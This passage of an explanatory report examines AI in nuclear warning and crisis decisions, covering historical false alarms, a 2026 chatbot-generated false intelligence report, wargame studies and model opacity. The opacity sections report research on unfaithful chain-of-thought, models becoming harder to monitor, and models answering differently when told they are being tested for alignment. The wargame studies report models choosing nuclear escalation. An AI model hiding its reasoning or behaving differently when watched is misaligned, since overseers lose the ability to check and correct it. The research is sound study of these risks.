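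Petrov's best evidence was therefore a belief about how the United States would start a nuclear war, which no sensor could have supplied. The belief was reasonable but could have been wrong, since an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut communications might begin with only a few missiles. Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure. He also thought his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

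Experts disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, argued that the Soviet leadership would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated. The timing gives his view some support, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American surprise attack. Pavel Podvig, a scholar of Russian nuclear forces, replies that at least three more levels of assessment stood between Petrov's command centre and a launch. He also believes the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single source of data could have led to a launch, although any government has an interest in making its arsenal sound safe.

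Podvig's argument makes it doubtful that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. But if Petrov had confirmed the warning, he would have put pressure on everyone above him, in a year when they were inclined to believe it. He was sceptical partly because Oko was new. An officer who had seen the system work well for years might have trusted it too readily, as some of Tao's participants did with their aid.

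### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by fixed rules and can fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. A battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signals, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer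 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado come close to a textbook case of automation bias. However, they were following their training, so the fault lay at least partly with the organisation, as Kahn and colleagues warn can happen. They also had little other evidence to consult, because their battery lacked some of its communications equipment and was working largely alone. One available clue was that Iraqi aircraft had not been flying, which made an anti-radiation missile unlikely. Petrov had used the same kind of reasoning, but the Patriot crew believed they would die if they wrongly dismissed the threat.

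On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer reportedly ordered only that the launchers be made ready, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, the soldiers' mistake was failing to anticipate that the battery would fire, rather than trusting the false missile track.

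The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance after the war and recommended giving operators more control. It also reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Operators who hesitated over every track might have spared the two aircraft but let a real missile through. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, a rate of about one fatal misclassification per 20,000 sorties was enough to cause both losses.

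### USS Vincennes in 1988

Writers often cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes as the opposite case, in which a crew overrode a machine that was right. On 3 July 1988, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

The official inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty confirmed that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the flight correctly. Its tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily within its normal air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and had transmitted a military code. The inquiry attributed these errors to stress and to "scenario fulfilment", in which people interpret what they see as the attack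 they expect.

Operators misread the data or reported it wrongly, and Rogers acted on what they told him. The inquiry did not find that anyone saw the correct data and rejected it, so "overrode" is the wrong word. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The design of the equipment also made mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he depended on spoken reports. An operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport Flight 655 had taken off from, so the military code probably came from another aircraft there. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but it recommended changes to the displays.

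The Vincennes case illustrates how correct data can fail to reach the person who decides. It is poor evidence of algorithm aversion, since nobody on board seems to have distrusted Aegis. Software that showed Rogers the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code might have saved the airliner, provided that he believed it.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

CNN reported a more recent incident involving a chatbot and China, a nuclear-armed rival (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 18 September 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East.

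The error began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to the summary of CNN's story in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), the information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military.

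The forces that received the report began preparing to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation was due to start. They learned that the analyst had used AI, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

This account rests entirely on four anonymous sources, and not all four support every detail. According to the extracts from CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were already in the air. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from a single source.

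CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's account also leaves unclear exactly how the analyst used AI and how officials discovered the mistake. It would help to know whether the chatbot's output indicated any uncertainty, whether the analyst looked at the manifest independently and, most of all, whether a routine check caught the error or one person happened to be suspicious.

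The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Later on the day of publication, a defence official told a Spanish news agency that the department would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans, but remained committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The statement neither confirmed nor denied the incident.

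Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) notes that the material the senators released did not independently establish what had happened. The senators' letter relies on public reports, so it does not corroborate CNN's sources.

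The incident matters for nuclear risk because a false picture of a rival's behaviour almost led to an armed confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. It did not involve NC3, no warning system indicated an attack, and none of the reports suggests that anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without an adequate check. It is less clearly true of the officers who prepared the operation, because they may not have known that AI was involved. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The officers trusted what they took for an analyst's judgement, so training them to be more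 sceptical of machines would not have helped unless the report had labelled the analysis as AI-generated.

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in the data and much harder to see its source. A 1993 case supports her first point. The United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none.

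The Yinhe affair caused a bitter diplomatic quarrel but no fighting, which is a reason to doubt that a boarding in 2026 would have led to war. But China had agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas the 2026 plan involved armed personnel during a war. Shots fired on deck, or a Chinese warship nearby, could have made the outcome much worse. Beijing's mild public reaction gives little guidance, because it would surely have been harsher if American forces had boarded the ship. Beijing had made no comment by the day after CNN's story. Two days after the story, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in which Chinese analysts called for joint work on AI safety.

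One of CNN's sources said that AI "hallucinations", plausible but false outputs, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools spread through the government. No one has published a count. CNN also found that organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output, so the check that worked in this case may not exist elsewhere.

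### The Minab school strike

The senators' letter also cites an American missile strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran, in late February 2026, on the first day of the war. According to one account, the dead included 120 children; another puts the toll at more than 150 people, mostly children. The letter refers to reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Investigators' reported findings make AI's role much less certain.

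The building had once been part of an Iranian naval facility, and the official American target database still listed it as one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out for the school.

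None of these failures requires AI. A planner working on paper from the same database could have chosen the same building. Shanahan, who once led the Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

AI may still have contributed by speeding up target selection. According to The Decoder, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Keating gives 1,000 as the number struck that day, so either the military attacked nearly everything the software suggested or one source confused the two figures. Neither account establishes that the software proposed the school. But a faster process would have used more old records and left less time to check each one. If, for example, one record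 in 200 were dangerously out of date, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such records, while a list of 50 would probably contain none.

Better software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare target records with public services such as Google Maps. This check could have flagged the school for a person to examine. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target, Keating reports. The change suggests that Maven had not been checking old intelligence adequately, but it does not prove that Maven selected this target.

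The errors involving the ship and the school therefore call for different remedies. In the ship case, AI apparently created a false claim that a careful reading of the evidence could have exposed. At Minab, the false claim had been in a database for years, and the person who had noticed the change had no effective way to correct the claim. Requiring analysts to check a chatbot's answers would address the first problem but not the second.

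### Which cases become known

These incidents cannot show how often people or machines are wrong, because the way they became public makes them unrepresentative. The Patriot losses and the Vincennes incident led to inquiries because they left wreckage and deaths. The Petrov alarm stayed secret until Petrov's former commander described it in the 1990s, and the Chinese ship incident became public only because people talked to reporters. People are also more likely to report a last-minute rescue than a case in which an operator correctly accepted a machine's correct output.

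The American alarms are unusual because they can be compared with a rough total of the times officers assessed warning data. A 1980 Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 3,700 routine conferences on such data in the 18 months to June 1980, only a handful of which led to the next level of alarm. Officers handled nearly all of them without incident, and hardly anyone remembers them. Successful warnings get little more attention. In January 2020, for example, American satellites detected the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Al Asad air base in Iraq, and troops there had time to take shelter.

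No state has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false, and an officer who disbelieved them all would have been right every time. Several people were right to doubt a machine, but we cannot tell from their cases how many of them would also have doubted a true warning.

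## Why is it hard to know the reasons behind a machine's warning or advice?

An officer who doubts a warning needs a way to find out where it came from. In 1980, engineers traced two false alarms to one faulty chip because they knew what each part of the equipment should do. Machine learning makes such tracing much harder. Decision opacity has four sources: the way neural networks compute, the lack of data on real nuclear attacks, secrecy, and the loss of detail when software summarises reports. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

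### Four sources of opacity

Suppose a satellite picks up a hot spot over the Pacific, software labels it a submarine-launched missile with 95 per cent confidence, and the duty officer wants to know why the software reached that conclusion.

With fixed-rule software, an engineer could name the rule the hot spot had met. A neural network, the most common kind of machine-learning model for images, has no such rule. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by learned numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function and repeats this with further layers of weights, until it arrives at one score for "missile" and another for "clutter". An engineer can print out every weight and reproduce the calculation exactly, but there may be millions of weights, and no single one amounts to a reason such as "it moved too fast to be a cloud". The officer could not learn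 from the printout whether the network had responded to a plume or to glare at the edge of the image.

Even if engineers understood every weight in the software, they would still lack data. Satellites have recorded many test launches and some conventional missile attacks, so developers can train software to recognize a single missile. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack, in which dozens of missiles might rise at once while the enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. Developers have to train and test the software for such an attack on simulations, which contain only what the designers thought to include. Shanahan writes that no current simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. Nobody, including the officer, can know how often the software is wrong about nuclear attacks.

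Secrecy may prevent people who know the reasons from sharing them. The training examples for a warning system may include classified measurements of foreign missiles, and the manufacturer may treat the design as a trade secret. A watch officer might therefore not know whether the examples included the type of missile being reported, or whether the software did badly in tests when the sun was low. Even the government may not know these things about commercial language models. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared eight such models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* but could not explain why they differed, because the developers do not disclose their training data or methods. Governments could choose to reduce this secrecy, for example by clearing watch officers to see test results.

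Summaries hide information that was in the original reports. Suppose the officer reports that one satellite has detected a hot spot, that the sun is low and that no radar has confirmed a missile. An intelligence centre reports a possible submarine launch based on the same satellite's data. A language model condenses both reports to "Two sources indicate a submarine launch." The summary omits the doubts and presents one observation as two, which defeats the purpose of independent confirmation. Something similar happened in 2026, when the standard format of the false report on the Chinese ship apparently gave no hint that a chatbot was behind it. Developers could largely prevent this by linking each claim in a summary to the original report, if someone has time to follow the links.

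### What "95 per cent confident" should mean

An officer can use a confidence score to judge how far to trust the software without understanding it, but only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If well-calibrated software gives each of 1,000 objects a 95 per cent chance of being a missile, about 950 of them will be missiles. If only 700 are, the software is overconfident. Good calibration alone does not make software useful. If one object in 1,000 were a missile, software that gave every object a score of 0.1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the officer tell which one was the missile.

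Software that is well calibrated in one setting can be badly calibrated in another. Suppose developers test the missile software on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, and find that 95 per cent of the objects with a score of 95 are missiles. A missile is then 19 times as likely as a false track to get that score. But the American warning satellites reportedly produce about 1,200 false tracks for each real launch. With that mixture, the odds that an object given a score of 95 by the same software is a missile are 19 to 1,200, a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

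Engineers know about this problem and can correct the scores if they know the new mixture. They don't know it in a crisis. A real launch is more likely than in peacetime, but the correction depends on how much more likely, which is what the officer is trying to judge.

No such correction is available when an object is unlike anything in the training data. A simple network that has learned only the categories "missile" and "clutter" has to divide its confidence between them. It might give a new kind of decoy a missile score of 99 because the decoy resembles a missile in the few features the network uses. The score does not reflect how unfamiliar the decoy is. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they can test it only on the unfamiliar inputs they think of.

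Miscalibrated scores could do more harm if software such as the threat-synthesis system the Pentagon has requested also used them to decide who sees an alert. If the scores were too high, alerts that needed human judgement might skip the analysts and go straight to automated processes.

### Do explanations help?

One common way to explain a model's output on an image is to highlight the parts of the image that affected the result most. The software covers up one part at a time, measures how far the model's score falls, and colours the parts that made the biggest difference. This can expose some faults, such as a network that responds to a smudge on the sensor. It would help less with the hot spot over the Pacific, because a missile plume and sunlight on a cloud would both appear as a coloured patch in the same place. The officer would learn where the network had responded but not whether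 it was right.

Language models can state their reasons in words, and many write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps read like an analyst's reasoning, but they may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority figure. If the hint changes the answer and the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a real cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments in which such hints systematically influenced models that did not mention them.

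Newer models have the same problem. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, often failed to mention what had driven their answers. For some kinds of hint, their reasoning was faithful as little as 25 per cent of the time, though this is the low end of the results. *Lie to Me* also cites research in which reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but that research tested only one kind of hint. Written reasoning therefore has some value as evidence, but a model swayed by the sentence "the general thinks this is real" might still write a page about trajectories without mentioning the general.

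Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that some methods used later in training gave models more control over what their written reasoning contained. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its tests of models before release, also finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Both organisations are mainly concerned with catching AI agents that misbehave, but an officer who relied on a model's stated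 reasons would face the same difficulty.

A third approach is to study the network's internal activity. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's answer from that activity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study in which probes revealed that models sometimes settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out. Probes thus provide a check on the model's own account, but they detect only what researchers have trained them to detect, and a duty officer with a few minutes to decide has no time for research. Such methods are more likely to help engineers find faults before a system enters service.

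Even an accurate explanation may not help people catch errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. Simply having an explanation could increase their trust in the AI and their over-reliance on it. When the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises similar findings from earlier research that users given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic.

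*Adjust for Trust* also proposes showing explanations only when people trust an AI too little. This might keep an officer from dismissing a correct warning, if the software could tell that the officer's trust was low. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making users do some of the reasoning, for example by asking them why the AI's recommendation might be wrong. Information about reliability may help more than an explanation. It improved doctors' scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial, although that trial did not compare it with explanations.

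### Language models as crisis advisers

Opacity is a bigger problem when a language model advises leaders on what to do than when a system warns of a missile. Radar can eventually confirm or contradict a missile warning, but no instrument can show whether raising the alert level is wise. Since researchers cannot read a model's reasons directly, they place models in imaginary crises and observe which actions the models choose.

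In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, lead invented countries while another model worked out the consequences of their decisions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes with little warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Most of the models took some violent or nuclear actions, but these were rare. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices.

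The most widely reported study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

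By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one made strategic nuclear threats in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. The 95 per cent figure may be a little too high because it counts every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats rather than strikes.

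The game's rules and briefings explain part of this result. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a side that gained enough territory won. A concession would therefore usually have lost territory, and the scoring, as Payne describes it, did not penalise civilian deaths. The briefings also encouraged escalation. According to one, backing down would lose the country its allies, and according to another, the side that struck first "will likely survive and dominate". A human player might well have escalated under such rules too. But the rules do not explain everything, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, the game lasted 40 turns without a nuclear strike.

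GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Payne attributes this to time pressure, but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of other features of the deadline games, some of which threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government. The size of the change matters more than its exact cause to anyone testing a potential adviser, because a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 to be restrained.

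The games also provide some evidence on whether a model's stated reasons determine its choices. Payne had the models write an analysis before they chose, and gave them that text when they made the decision. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about a limit short of all-out nuclear war and never went beyond it. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its position was deteriorating and held back anyway. Someone reading that analysis might have predicted a much more forceful choice.

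The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, uses 151 short scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. About half are on escalation and the rest are on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying the country that the model was advising and adding sentences that increased the pressure. They put each question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

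The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Part of the gap between the 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent arises because Payne counted whole games, not answers. If two players made 15 decisions each, and each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. Differences in rules and briefings probably explain much of the rest.

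The benchmark's most important finding is that models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. Even a model that gave its preferred answer 85 per cent of the time would give five matching answers to only about 44 per cent of questions, so the 43 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. But such a model would give at least four matching answers to about 84 per cent of questions, and the tested models did so for only 67 per cent. They were therefore quite consistent on some questions and very erratic on others.

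Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a setting that adds some randomness, and they shuffled the options each time. An organisation could use a setting that makes a model give the same answer more often, but that would hide the uncertainty from the user without improving the advice. Consistent models were not always more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, recommended no escalation more often than any other but also recommended nuclear use most often.

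A model's behaviour on one subject was also a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A government therefore could not predict a model's advice on a treaty by testing how the model handles a crisis.

The wording of a question can also greatly change a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against one without them. A launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the language, but some of the other four launched much less often when the question was in Japanese. Touchent suggests that this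 is because Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, but could not examine the training data to check.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a full-scale war, under 32 combinations of conditions such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the time, the question began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model was less willing to start the war when this sentence was included. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but when it was added, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. Chupilkin stresses that this does not establish deception, and the models may have taken the sentence as a hint about what kind of answer was wanted.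 But a model that passes an obvious safety test may still give different advice in a command post.

| Change to the question | Models | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese instead of English, when neither side was ahead | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches fell from 93% to 17% of runs | Touchent |
| Added instruction to do all analysis in English, when its side was already winning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches rose from 40% to 93% | Touchent |
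| The same instruction, but for analysis in Japanese instead of English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Launches fell from 93% to 37% | Touchent |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Average of eight models | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| Added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points | Jensen and colleagues |
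| Added sentence about being tested | Average of 20 models | Willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100 | Chupilkin |

Some of these changes are reasonable. North Korea and the United States have different forces and doctrines, so good advice to one could be bad advice to the other. A change in recommendation is much harder to justify when it results from the language in which the model does its analysis. An adviser's staff might not realize that the language could affect the result.

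### What crisis games can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games of this kind provide data on language models but not on how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use the games to predict human decisions. The objection is weaker when the question is how a model might advise a human leader, because that depends on the model's behaviour.

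Panda and Reddie also offer a plausible explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which has much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts may therefore have learned a distorted picture of how leaders think. They admit that they are reasoning under great uncertainty, and none of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

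The games are a poor basis for estimating how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. A government's system would have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, and officials could ask it follow-up questions. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system might behave differently from the models they tested and would need its own evaluation. Developers have also released newer models since the study. The researchers had no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models gave worse advice than experts would have.

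The games are much better evidence that a model's advice can depend on details its users would not expect to matter. A few clear cases are enough to show this, and several research teams have now found some with different models and methods. A government considering an AI adviser should therefore ask each question many times, in different wordings, before relying on the answer, though there may be no time for that in a real crisis.

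### Is tested reliability enough?

Some people think opacity matters less than this suggests, because human advisers are opaque too. A president cannot see how a general reached a judgment, and people often construct reasons for a decision after making it. Petrov gave several reasons for his decision in 1983, and nobody can know which one decided it. Older software can be just as opaque to its users. The Patriot's rules for classifying aircraft were written down, but that did not help the crew who shot down the Tornado. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. On this view, commanders should ask how often a system is right and not worry about how it works.

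Engineers can test software on some tasks, such as sorting missile tracks, because they can usually find out afterwards what each track was. If the software made fewer mistakes than operators did, including on new types of missile, it would generally be reasonable to use it even if nobody could explain its weights.

The argument fails for the judgement that matters most, because nobody can test a system on real nuclear attacks the way a drug is tested on patients. Under a statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no mistakes in a number of independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as three divided by that number, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that a system misses fewer than one attack in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and those tests would have to be representative of real attacks. Engineers can run 3,000 simulations,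 but they cannot know how closely the simulations resemble a real attack.

Peacetime operation does provide some data on false alarms, but not much. By the same rule, ten years without a false report of an attack would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Peacetime data would also reveal little about how the system performs in a crisis. Advice from language models is even harder to evaluate, because experts often disagree about what the right answer would have been.

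Nobody has measured how well officers recognise a real nuclear attack either. But human advisers have some advantages. A president can ask a general what would change his mind and compare the answer with other advisers' views. Different people also tend to make different mistakes, whereas two command posts that use the same model may well make the same mistake at the same time and take their matching results for independent agreement. These advantages are limited, because generals can be wrong about their own reasons and advisers may share a false assumption.

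When nobody can measure a system's reliability, the most useful explanation is one that lets people check the evidence. For the hot spot over the Pacific, the software could list which satellite detected it, where a missile would be by now, and which radar should pick it up and when. The officer could check all of this without understanding how the network works, just as officers in 1979 checked a warning by contacting the satellite and radar sites directly. Advice on how to respond is much harder to check this way. For example, if a model predicts that an adversary will back down when the United States raises its alert level, the only sure way to test that is to do it.

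## What happens when rivals cannot tell how much a state relies on AI?

When the United States raises its alert level, its rivals have to work out why. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening consequences that outweigh its benefits, depends on them judging this correctly. A government has reason to hold back if it believes that attacking would bring retaliation and that it won't be attacked if it holds back. If it mistakes a rival's precaution for preparation to attack, it may conclude that it has nothing to gain by waiting.

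Rivals can observe a state's missile forces more easily than its reliance on AI. Intelligence agencies can count missile silos in satellite photographs, and a new silo takes months to dig. But a command post looks the same from above whether its officers study raw radar data or follow a program's recommendations. An update can also change a program's role overnight, for example by letting it act on alerts that it previously only displayed, so even a well-placed spy's report may soon be out of date. When a rival sees military activity, such as a bomber taking off, it cannot tell whether a leader ordered the flight, an officer accepted a machine's recommendation or a program malfunctioned. The rival may not know that the AI system exists, and even the officers who use it may not know why it made a recommendation.

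### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) describes a hypothetical "flash war" between China and the United States, both of which have AI systems advising their leaders. At 06:30 a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it. Bots and deepfakes inflame the reaction online. By 07:15 cyber intrusions against American and Taiwanese military networks are surging, Chinese satellites are making defensive manoeuvres, China's automated military logistics are starting up and some of its mobile nuclear launchers are moving.

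The logistics may have started without an order from anyone in Beijing. The American system still treats all this activity as an impending threat, and at 07:20 it recommends a show of force. Five minutes later the White House approves a flight over the strait by an autonomous bomber.

Washington intends the flight as a warning. The Chinese system detects heavier communications traffic between the US Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon, as is normal during such an operation, and by 07:40 it has raised its estimate of the threat of a pre-emptive American strike. At 07:45 it recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces in the Pacific. China's military leaders, afraid of losing their forces, agree at 07:50. At 07:55 the American system warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike. The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions of people.

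The story is fiction, and its last steps require both governments to approve drastic action within minutes based on a machine's output. Real leaders might well call each other first. The early steps are easier to believe because they require only that an automatic action look deliberate.

How much the logistics activity should alarm American analysts depends on what they know about the Chinese system. Suppose, with made-up figures, that they see a 5 per cent chance that China is preparing an attack, and that such preparations would set the logistics in motion 80 per cent of the time. If only a commander can start the logistics, and would do so after 4 per cent of such collisions when no attack was planned, seeing the activity should raise the analysts' estimate to about 51 per cent. If software can also start the logistics automatically, so that they run after 20 per cent of such collisions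 when no attack was planned, the estimate should rise to only about 17 per cent. Analysts who know nothing about the software cannot tell which estimate to use.

The same uncertainty can weaken a deliberate signal. If Beijing moved its launchers to show that it was serious and Washington attributed the move to software, the warning would fail, and Beijing might then try something more dangerous.

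A wargame gives some evidence that these problems can arise. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of conventional conflict, players signaled resolve by putting their weapons on different autonomous settings. This kind of signal works poorly if the other side cannot see the settings. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. According to the study, machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. One game cannot establish how often these problems would occur.

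### Why a leader might want to give up control

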